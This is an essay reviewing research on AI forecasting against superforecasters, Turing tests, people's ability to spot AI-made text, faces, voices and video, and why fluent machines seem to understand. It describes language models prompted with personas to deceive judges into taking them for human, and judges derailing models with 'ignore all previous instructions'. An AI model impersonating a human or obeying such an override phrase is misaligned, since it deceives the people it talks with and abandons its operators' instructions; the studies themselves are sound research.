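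ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). A forecaster who was off by about 14 percentage points on every question would score 0.02 worse, which is the size of this gap. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

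Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price after allowing for the number of entrants tested. A bot that copied the price would have done about as well as the best entrants, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a bot has good judgement of its own.

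### What "meaningfully outperform" would require

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that the two predictions are already false or soon will be, and draws a parallel with the history of chess. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction false. The prediction was that bots would not meaningfully outperform a trained team, and so far they have only matched one.

The bots' rapid improvement so far also doesn't show whether people are near the limit of what anyone can predict. The bots should catch up with people in either case, but they should keep improving after that only if people are far from the limit.

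Narayanan and Kapoor set no threshold for a meaningful lead, and they admit their predictions are hard to make precise. For example, they are unsure how to treat an AI that wins only because people are poorly calibrated. A fair test would at least have to be limited to geopolitical questions, whereas Metaculus's professionals also forecast company results and cryptocurrency prices. It would also need more questions than the 99 the professionals answered in the spring contest. Scores there varied so much that a true lead of two points, equivalent to saying 71.4% instead of 70%, would take about 330 questions to reach twice its standard error. Ten questions about one election wouldn't count as ten separate tests, because a single surprise could decide them all.

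A machine can be more accurate than people, but by too little to matter. An insurer that prices thousands of policies could profit from one extra percentage point of accuracy, but the same gain would hardly help a government deciding once whether to evacuate an embassy.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimated how much the best possible AI could improve on a prediction market. He imagined a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. Depending on his assumptions, the AI's average forecast would be between 54% and 62%. He calls some of this "napkin math". Forecasting 54% instead of 50% would add about eight points in Metaculus's scoring. A lead of that size should show up in a contest of 99 questions, and the summer result makes it unlikely that current bots have one.

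### Limits that turned out to be human

Protein structure prediction and mathematics give the best reasons to doubt that people are near the limit of what is possible. Scientists had worked on predicting protein structures for decades before AlphaFold far surpassed their best methods. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, until Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. In both cases a correct answer existed all along, and people were limited by their ability to find it. But while a problem remains unsolved, it is hard to tell whether human ability is the obstacle.

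Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these tasks, like chess and unlike predicting an election, involve little chance, because a theorem is either true or false and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. They also accept that machines can far outperform people at some tasks, and claim only that such tasks are relatively few.

Even when some error is unavoidable, people may not be close to the lowest error possible. Hurricane forecasting is a strong example. The atmosphere is chaotic, so some of the error in a five-day forecast must be irreducible, and professional forecasters already had excellent computer models. Google DeepMind's model still predicted storms' tracks more accurately than the official forecasts did.

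The argument would also be impossible to refute if anyone could reclassify a task as "like chess" after a machine had outperformed people at it. Naming forecasting and persuasion in advance was a good decision because it gave critics something to test.

The evidence about how much geopolitical forecasts can improve is indirect. Daniel Reeves, who thinks AI may soon level off, points to a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for films' box-office takings. This suggests there was little left to predict. Alexander replies that sports leagues keep teams evenly matched because nobody would watch a game with a known result. The best forecasts in the sports data improved on guessing 50% every time by 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for the professionals on Metaculus.

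Guessing 50% every time scores 0.25, while the professionals still have an error of about 0.12. Some of that error must be irreducible, but nobody knows how much. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. One reason for caution is that elections provide far less practice than games do. AlphaZero could play millions of games in a few hours, while a forecasting system has to learn from a limited number of past events and wait for new ones.

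### People who use the machines

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether it is fair to compare AI with people working alone. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and the two see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

Chess players tried such a partnership in 1998. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

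In 2005, a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that they were skilled at directing the programs to look deeper into the right positions. For some years, people took the result as evidence that a person and a machine together would beat either alone.

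The engines then got much better, and their human partners had less and less to add. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that a person in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. People still have some insights that engines lack. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that Stockfish would beat any person but doesn't understand every position better than every person.

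The claim about people using AI is true in chess only in a weak sense. Anyone who copies an engine's moves plays as well as the engine, even if they contribute nothing themselves.

Even that weak version holds only if people know when to defer. In chess this is easy, because the engine is nearly always right. It is harder when a machine is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. GPT-4, for example, made the consultants worse at the investment problem. People can also err by overruling a machine that is right.

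Forecasting may now be where chess was around 2005, with people and machines about equally good but making different mistakes. If so, a team of both could well beat either alone. Researchers could test this by showing some professional forecasters the bots' forecasts, then comparing the professionals' accuracy with that of the bots alone. The test would be worth repeating every year, since human help eventually stopped improving the play of chess programs.

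### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position that depends much less on human performance being near a limit. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with verifiable answers and its results on open-ended tasks.

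Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's potential and the practical obstacles it faces seriously, and want society to prepare by reforming its institutions and becoming more resilient. Some people instead expect superintelligence to easily overcome every practical obstacle, and some don't take AI's potential seriously.

This fits with AI as Normal Technology's later guide to the original essay, which describes the core of the thesis as an account of how technology affects society rather than any specific forecast. A bot that clearly beat the best human forecasters would not refute that account, because a ministry might still take years to start using the bot.

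Such a bot would matter more to another argument in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would be much easier to control if it was not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. If machines do become far better than people at forecasting or persuasion, this reason to expect people to stay in control weakens, even if organisations adopt the technology slowly.

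## Can people tell machine output from human output?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and must say which is the person. The machine tries to pass as human. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes the person as trying to help the judge. If judges can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

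Typed conversation can cover almost any subject, so Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. He thought that if the machine did as well as the human player on all of them, people would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He also predicted that in about fifty years, a machine would fool an average judge in at least 30% of five-minute games. Researchers now usually require 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

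### Two conversations at once

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge saw both chats side by side and had five minutes to question the two players, in messages of up to 300 characters. The judge then picked the player they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason, but never learned whether they were right.

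The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s. The language models got a short prompt with instructions to take a Turing test and convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

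| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every game had one person and one machine, so a judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time. Judges mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the person in 185 of 254 games (73%). They usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they weren't guessing in general.

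If the judges had reversed every verdict about this version of GPT-4.5, they would have been right 73% of the time. They noticed a difference between the model and the people but misinterpreted it, so in a strict sense GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, and one real person might regularly beat another at this game. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old too.

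By Turing's own figure of 30%, GPT-4.5 did well enough even without the persona. GPT-4o and ELIZA did not.

### Why GPT-4o scored 21% in one test and 77% in another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for human 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation. In that study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had a persona prompt. Each judge talked to only one partner before saying whether it was a person or an AI, so judges who talked to GPT-4o had no real person to compare it with.

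When a judge talks to only one partner, a machine's score should be compared with the score for real people rather than with 50%, because a trusting judge could call everyone human. The judges in this study called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people human 71% of the time, a difference of only six percentage points. If half the partners had been machines, judges with these habits would have been right about 47% of the time, the average of 71% for people and 23% for GPT-4o.

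The two tests differ in both prompt and design, so we can't tell from the scores alone which mattered more. But in the three-party game, adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score with everything else unchanged, so the persona probably accounts for much of GPT-4o's gain as well.

Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party game with 205 people from Prolific, fixing the time at 15 minutes instead of five. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges picked as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa-3.1 got 56%, down from 65% among the earlier Prolific judges, though that drop could be chance. ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time may have helped a little, but judges still couldn't pick out the person when the machine was a language model with a persona.

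### What judges ask, and what misleads them

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked the kind of question Turing had in mind, about knowledge or reasoning, in only 12%. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the other player to ignore all previous instructions. Judges chose their own tactics, though, so these judges may just have been better at the game. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because language models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as falling in love.

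The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots. Most of the time, though, they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow student.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a machine than English, because models have seen far less of it and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, without a time limit. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times (47%), wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This is chance level, but with so few games, the data would also fit a true accuracy of 60% among judges who reached a decision.

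The judges' mistakes came mainly from how they read the answers, whatever questions they had asked. One judge asked both players what advice they would give their ten-year-old self, then chose the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb as the human's. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human in 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. They were relying on language style, which has been the best clue for catching people who impersonate members of another group.

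Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life or for known limits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Whether a model can pass as a member therefore depends on the group. It also depends on the model's age. Jones and Bergen report that judges in earlier three-party tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

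### Reading without asking

Most people who come across machine text online only read it. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of Turing tests that others had conducted. These readers were right less than half the time, and did worse than the judges who had asked the questions.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people judged whether text, images or voices came from a machine. The researchers concluded that people did not do reliably better than chance in 17 of the studies (2,285 participants) and that they did in six others (916 participants). Accuracy ranged from 28%, for language instructors trying to spot machine translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics judging one AI poem. The studies differed too much for Ramos to combine them into one average.

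Experience in a field often did little to help people tell machine writing from human writing. Members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly classified 56% of personal statements, and surgeons correctly classified 54% of manuscripts in their specialty.

Some of the evidence that people can't tell machine output from human output is weaker than it looks. Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of judges, even when each judge rated many items. In one study, two people who rate applications for a physical therapy course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two judges, the margin of error extends down to about one-third accuracy, so Ramos doesn't count this result as clearly above chance. Only two of the 24 results for text are counted as clearly above chance, but many of the other 22 come from studies with fewer than 25 judges,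 which can't rule out a modest skill.

A text's content may also affect guesses about who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers identified AI-written disinformation as machine-made 58.6% of the time, but truthful AI text only 44.6% of the time. Readers may have expected machines to write falsehoods. The operator of a dishonest account could exploit this by posting accurate machine-written text for months before posting anything false.

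### Faces

Newer image generators do not always make more convincing faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators, mixed with real photographs. About half the participants then watched a short video about the typical flaws of one generator and practised on five examples. The table gives their accuracy on single images from that generator before and after this training.

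| Generator | Year | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 58% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 70% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 2025 | 82% | 94% |

The two newest generators tend to make faces that look too perfect, which people notice without help. StyleGAN2's flaws are small and local, such as earrings that don't match. Participants grew more accurate and more confident. Both gains lasted among the 342 who returned five months later.

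Guo and colleagues used the generators' images as they came. A fraudster could make fifty faces and keep the most convincing one, or ask for a less flattering photograph, so these scores probably overstate how well people would do against someone trying to fool them. In a study of landscapes and buildings covered in Ramos's review, people did worse with one generator, FLUX.1-dev, recognising only 29% of its images as machine-made.

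### Voices

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), this figure comes from an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged whether a clone and a real recording had the same speaker. It therefore measures how much the clones sounded like the people they copied. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, the listeners were right about 60% of the time.

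When a caller claims to be someone's daughter, whether the parent believes it depends on how much the voice sounds like hers, because the parent is asking whether it is her voice and probably isn't thinking about AI.

Listeners did worse with scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short clips, half of them synthetic, in which a caller warned of bank fraud or announced a prize. The human and synthetic voices read identical scripts, with every "um" written in. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, and were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong. They took pauses and filler words as signs of a person, although the synthetic voices had them too.

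The experiment used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices. A person reading "um" from a script may sound stiff, which could explain why most listeners labelled five of the eight human clips as AI. Listeners might not score below chance with other voices, but their misplaced confidence fits a 2021 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, which found that people overestimated their ability to spot deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI.

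### Video

Köbis and colleagues' experiment used video, for which there is less recent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people identified 10.7% of AI-generated videos, and 21.6% when a label warned them. These percentages cover only the AI-generated videos, so nobody can calculate people's overall accuracy and compare it with 50% without also knowing how often the same people called real videos fake.

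Sun and colleagues report that people were better at telling real political speeches from fake ones when they could hear or watch them than when they could only read them. The deepfakes were harder to spot when a computer generated the audio than when a voice actor recorded it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Experimenters usually make about half the items fake, but outside the laboratory the share may be far lower. Suppose that 5% of items are fake, and that a viewer correctly judges 60% of the real items and 60% of the fake ones, matching the overall accuracy of Barrington's listeners. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are fake, and the viewer flags 30 of them as fake. The viewer also wrongly flags 40% of the 950 real items, or 380. So 30 of the 410 flagged items are fake, or about 7%.

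In general, if b is the share of fakes and a is the viewer's accuracy,

share of flagged items that are fake = b·a / [b·a + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

| Viewer's accuracy | Flagged items that are fake, if 5% of all items are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 60% |
| 90% | 32% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 99% |

A viewer who calls everything real would be right 95% of the time in this example, but would never catch a fake. Whether to flag more depends on how much harm a missed fake would do. A bank can reasonably phone back many honest customers to stop one large theft, but a teacher who accuses students on the same evidence would mostly accuse innocent ones.

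Even in experiments, people often mistake other people for machines. The judges who talked to GPT-4o took 29% of real people for AI. If only 5% of their partners had been bots, about 4% of those they called AI would have been bots, slightly below the 5% expected if they had picked at random. In the earlier test with GPT-4, people took about a third of human partners for AI. Judges who wrongly thought GPT-4 was human were 73% confident on average, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes Turing test*.

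### People who do better

Some people are very good at recognising machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer paid people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. Five of the annotators often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. These five had no special training, and they did well even when the researchers had paraphrased the machine text to disguise it. They looked for words that AI often uses, formality and a lack of originality.

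A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.7% of the time. But most studies find individual accuracy far below 93%.

The Turing tests give mixed evidence on whether familiarity helps. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the models. In the 2026 experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. These results may differ from those of Russell's annotators because the material differs. A model's habits can show over the hundreds of words in an article, while a chat message has at most 300 characters, and the persona prompt replaces the model's usual style with another. Writing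 with chatbots also makes people read their prose closely, which frequent use alone may not do.

People can be much better at recognizing a machine when they know they might encounter one. In a small study in Ramos's review, women who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. Most experiments warn all participants, so they may overstate how often people notice machine output in daily life.

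Training works best when it covers the flaws of the generator that made the fake. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test, a general lesson about flaws in AI faces lowered people's accuracy on single images from 88% to 81%. The lesson covered flaws that this generator rarely has. Hearing examples of deepfake voices beforehand helped listeners only slightly. Someone who learns to spot one generator's mistakes may need a new lesson when another generator comes out, and won't know which generator a stranger has used.

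### Does the Turing test measure the machine or the judge?

On one view, the Turing test measures a real ability of the machine. In the three-party version, a model has to seem more human than a real person the judge is also questioning, while answering questions that nobody chose in advance. ELIZA can't do this. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can fail for superficial reasons, such as the wrong vocabulary, but can't win on style alone. Segersven and Henttonen think that talking like a member of a community takes more competence than the phrase "surface mimicry" suggests.

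In 2026 Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish test suggests that models are getting better at this. Segersven and Henttonen asked a model to write the persona prompt, and it proposed short replies, small hesitations, some sarcasm and an imperfect memory. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped.

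On another view, the test measures what judges believe about people and machines. GPT-4.5 was equally intelligent with and without the persona, yet judges took it for human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o without a persona, partly because some judges thought an AI would never be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better signs of a human, so a model that knows more must leave out more of what it knows to pass. Bergen now describes the test as increasingly a measure of humanlikeness, but judgments of humanlikeness also depend on what judges expect humans to be like. If people come to associate slang and missing commas with chatbots, the same persona could start to fail.

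The first answer explains why ELIZA loses and GPT-4.5 can win. The second explains why GPT-4.5 beats real people, which it can't do by being more human than they are. Neither gives much support to Turing's original inference that a machine that passes has general intelligence, because most judges never asked questions that would have tested general intelligence, and a model can talk like a bored 19-year-old for five minutes without being good at anything else.

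Better judges would help separate the machine's ability from the judges' mistakes. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct verdicts and letting people practise with feedback. If practised judges began to catch a model that had fooled them before, a good part of its earlier success would have been due to their wrong expectations, but if they kept failing after hundreds of games, the conversation would contain little that anyone could use to tell the model from a person.

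## Why do people credit fluent machines with understanding?

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chat program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. It had no knowledge of the world beyond a list of words and stock phrases, yet some users treated it as though it understood them.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA searched each sentence a user typed for keywords (Weizenbaum, 1966). Each keyword came with templates for splitting the sentence and rules for building a reply from the pieces. Suppose a user types "I am worried about my exams." The words "I am" match a template that keeps whatever comes after them. The program changes "my" to "your", puts a stock phrase in front and prints "How long have you been worried about your exams?"

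The user then types "My sister thinks you can't help me." One of Weizenbaum's templates is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into "My sister thinks", "you", "can't help" and "me". The paired rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), keeps only the third piece, so the reply is "What makes you think I can't help you?"

This reply is slightly wrong, because the sister thought so, not the user. But a user could easily take it as a therapist's way of asking whether they agree with her. When a sentence had no keyword, the program printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. The rules ignored the meaning of the words they moved around, so the program would answer "I am seventeen penguins" with "How long have you been seventeen penguins?"

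Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought that speakers credit their partner with knowledge and insight to keep feeling understood, and that the speakers supply this knowledge and insight themselves.

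Weizenbaum was interested in the illusion of machine intelligence before he wrote ELIZA. His first paper, *How to make a computer appear intelligent* (1962), described a simple strategy for the board game gomoku that created "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he meant ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and did not set out to invent the chatbot.

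### What ELIZA's users believed

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he added that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it.

These are anecdotes, with no count of how many users reacted this way, and he published the famous one a decade after the program. The secretary's request also has a simpler explanation, which is that most people don't want their employer to read their private writing. They would want the same privacy for a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. In recent Turing tests, judges who could compare ELIZA with a person usually identified it as the machine.

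*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes finding an original printout of the program in Weizenbaum's archives and running it on an emulated 1960s computer. Researchers could now run a proper experiment by asking people how much the program understands, showing them its rules, and asking again.

### Social rules for machines

Better evidence comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues ran in the 1990s. In one, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance on that same computer, on a second computer or on paper. They gave higher ratings on the same computer, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. Participants knew it was a machine and denied that they would be polite to one. Nass concluded that cues such as language trigger social habits even when people don't believe the machine has feelings.

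In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found no such effect. She suggested that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. Desktop computers had become ordinary by then and don't hold conversations, so the same people might still be polite to a chatbot.

Politeness is weak evidence of how much ability people see in a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory by Spatola and colleagues in which people humanise machines through three independent processes, which are crediting them with thought, crediting them with emotion, and treating them as alive. If the processes are independent, someone can thank a chatbot warmly without trusting its arithmetic any more.

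### Babbling and skimming

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that simple programs can also seem to understand because much human talk doesn't take much understanding either. Hanson's *Better Babblers* describes knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. At the lowest level, a writer knows which word tends to follow one or two others, and programs can learn such "low order correlations" from large collections of text. An expert's choice of words also depends on a deep structure of concepts, which is much harder to learn this way.

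Hanson uses "babbling" for talk that relies mostly on simple correlations, such as which words tend to appear together. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought the median student learned little more than these correlations. Such a student might know that "heavy", "fall" and "fast" belong together and write a passable paragraph about gravity, but still say that a heavy ball falls faster than a light one in a vacuum. Hanson thought that most polite conversation and many inspirational talks were babbling too. This is one professor's impression, and an exam doesn't show what a bored student could do with more effort.

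Sarah Constantin applied the idea to readers after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Constantin, 2019) discusses a news story that GPT-2 wrote about a herd of unicorns. In the story, a scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, although Ovid was a Roman poet with no connection to horns. The next sentence gives them four horns. In a fantasy story, also by GPT-2, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk.

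When Constantin skimmed GPT-2's samples, they all looked normal. She noticed the absurdities in a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, but none in a passage about video games, which didn't interest her. Some acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test against "humans on autopilot".

Constantin did not run an experiment, and OpenAI had picked the samples to show GPT-2 at its best. Her title also exaggerates, because a person who skims an article about video games can still concentrate on a contract, while GPT-2 could not switch to a more careful way of reading.

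She also reported that she couldn't tell how well people reason from casual conversation. Job applicants all struck her as bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple mathematics problem. Commenters disagreed, and one recalled that first impressions of new classmates had usually matched the school's later sorting by ability. Constantin replied that some people may ask more probing questions than she does. If so, a fluent machine would more easily mislead people who only make small talk, as most judges in the recent Turing tests did.

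### Readers of better models

Constantin's 2019 view that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning no longer holds. A system limited to low-order correlations could not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so dismissing today's models as babblers would be a mistake.

Her observation about readers still holds, and in one way their task has become harder. GPT-2 contradicted itself from one sentence to the next, so anyone who concentrated could catch it. Current models seldom do this, and a careful reader may find nothing wrong with a false passage. Steven Schwartz needed to search a legal database, not just read closely, to find out that the decisions he cited in Mata v. Avianca were invented.

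Constantin advised readers to "default to null", which means treating a passage they can't follow as though they had never read it. Readers often assume instead that the passage is true and that they have missed something. Her advice is sensible unless there is an independent check. Hardly anyone can follow the Riemann proof, for example, but people have good reason to believe it because software checked it.

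### Why fluency means less in a machine

People have good reason to take a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding when it comes from another person. Suppose that 90% of students who understand a topic can explain it fluently, and that 20% of those who don't can do so from memory. An examiner who thinks a student has a 50% chance of understanding should be about 82% sure after a fluent explanation:

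0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

Now suppose a machine explains a topic fluently 99% of the time when it can use the idea and 95% of the time when it can't. The same calculation gives only 51%:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

These percentages are invented, but they show how an examiner could go wrong by treating the machine like a student. Exam results can mislead in the same way, as in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example of IQ scores.

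### How people generalise from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how much people infer from one answer about how a model will answer other questions. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

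For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore searched for pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

When people see a model answer a question correctly, they expect it to get related questions right, but not every question. This is reasonable with a person but can mislead them about a machine whose abilities are uneven. For example, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a footballer would be playing after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

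A better model can even give worse results because of this. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying both, a user might give the first model only arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If the user asks the same number of questions on each subject, the first model will always be right and the second will be wrong a third of the time.

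Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to test eight real models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When mistakes counted far more, as they would for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with a score of 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392.

The reversal is less impressive than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, so the two models differ by only one or two percentage points. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. More importantly, people would have given each of the eight models about a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. BERT estimated these figures, though, for people who had seen a single answer from an unnamed model. Someone who uses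 the same model every day may know its weak points much better.

### Correct definitions and failed examples

Asking someone to define a concept is one of the most natural ways to test whether they understand it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

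Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" for a concept as a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A machine may interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

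"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a blank in a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

| Task, after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of wrong answers |
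|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate because guessing would get half of those questions right, and they wanted a rate of 1 to mean chance level. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It then halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only the first, so it makes the models look better than they were.

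The reply's main objection, that Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people, is stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so without human scores we can't tell whether 28% or 40% is unusual for someone who has given a correct definition. The reply's guess is that people would do better, but nobody has checked.

Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To show that it could use this idea, a model had to invent a game with nine outcomes, a set number of them Pareto optimal, sometimes without repeating any payoff. A person who understands the idea could still make a mistake on this task. In psychology, the models had to identify whether Reddit posts showed biases such as "naive cynicism", and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer.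 A model that disagreed with the majority may have understood the bias but interpreted the post differently.

Another of their tests avoids disputed answers by checking whether a model is consistent. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then later classified them. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, did so only about 1.5% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded answers to questions they had made up themselves. Its grades were wrong or inconsistent about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

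### Similar gaps in newer models

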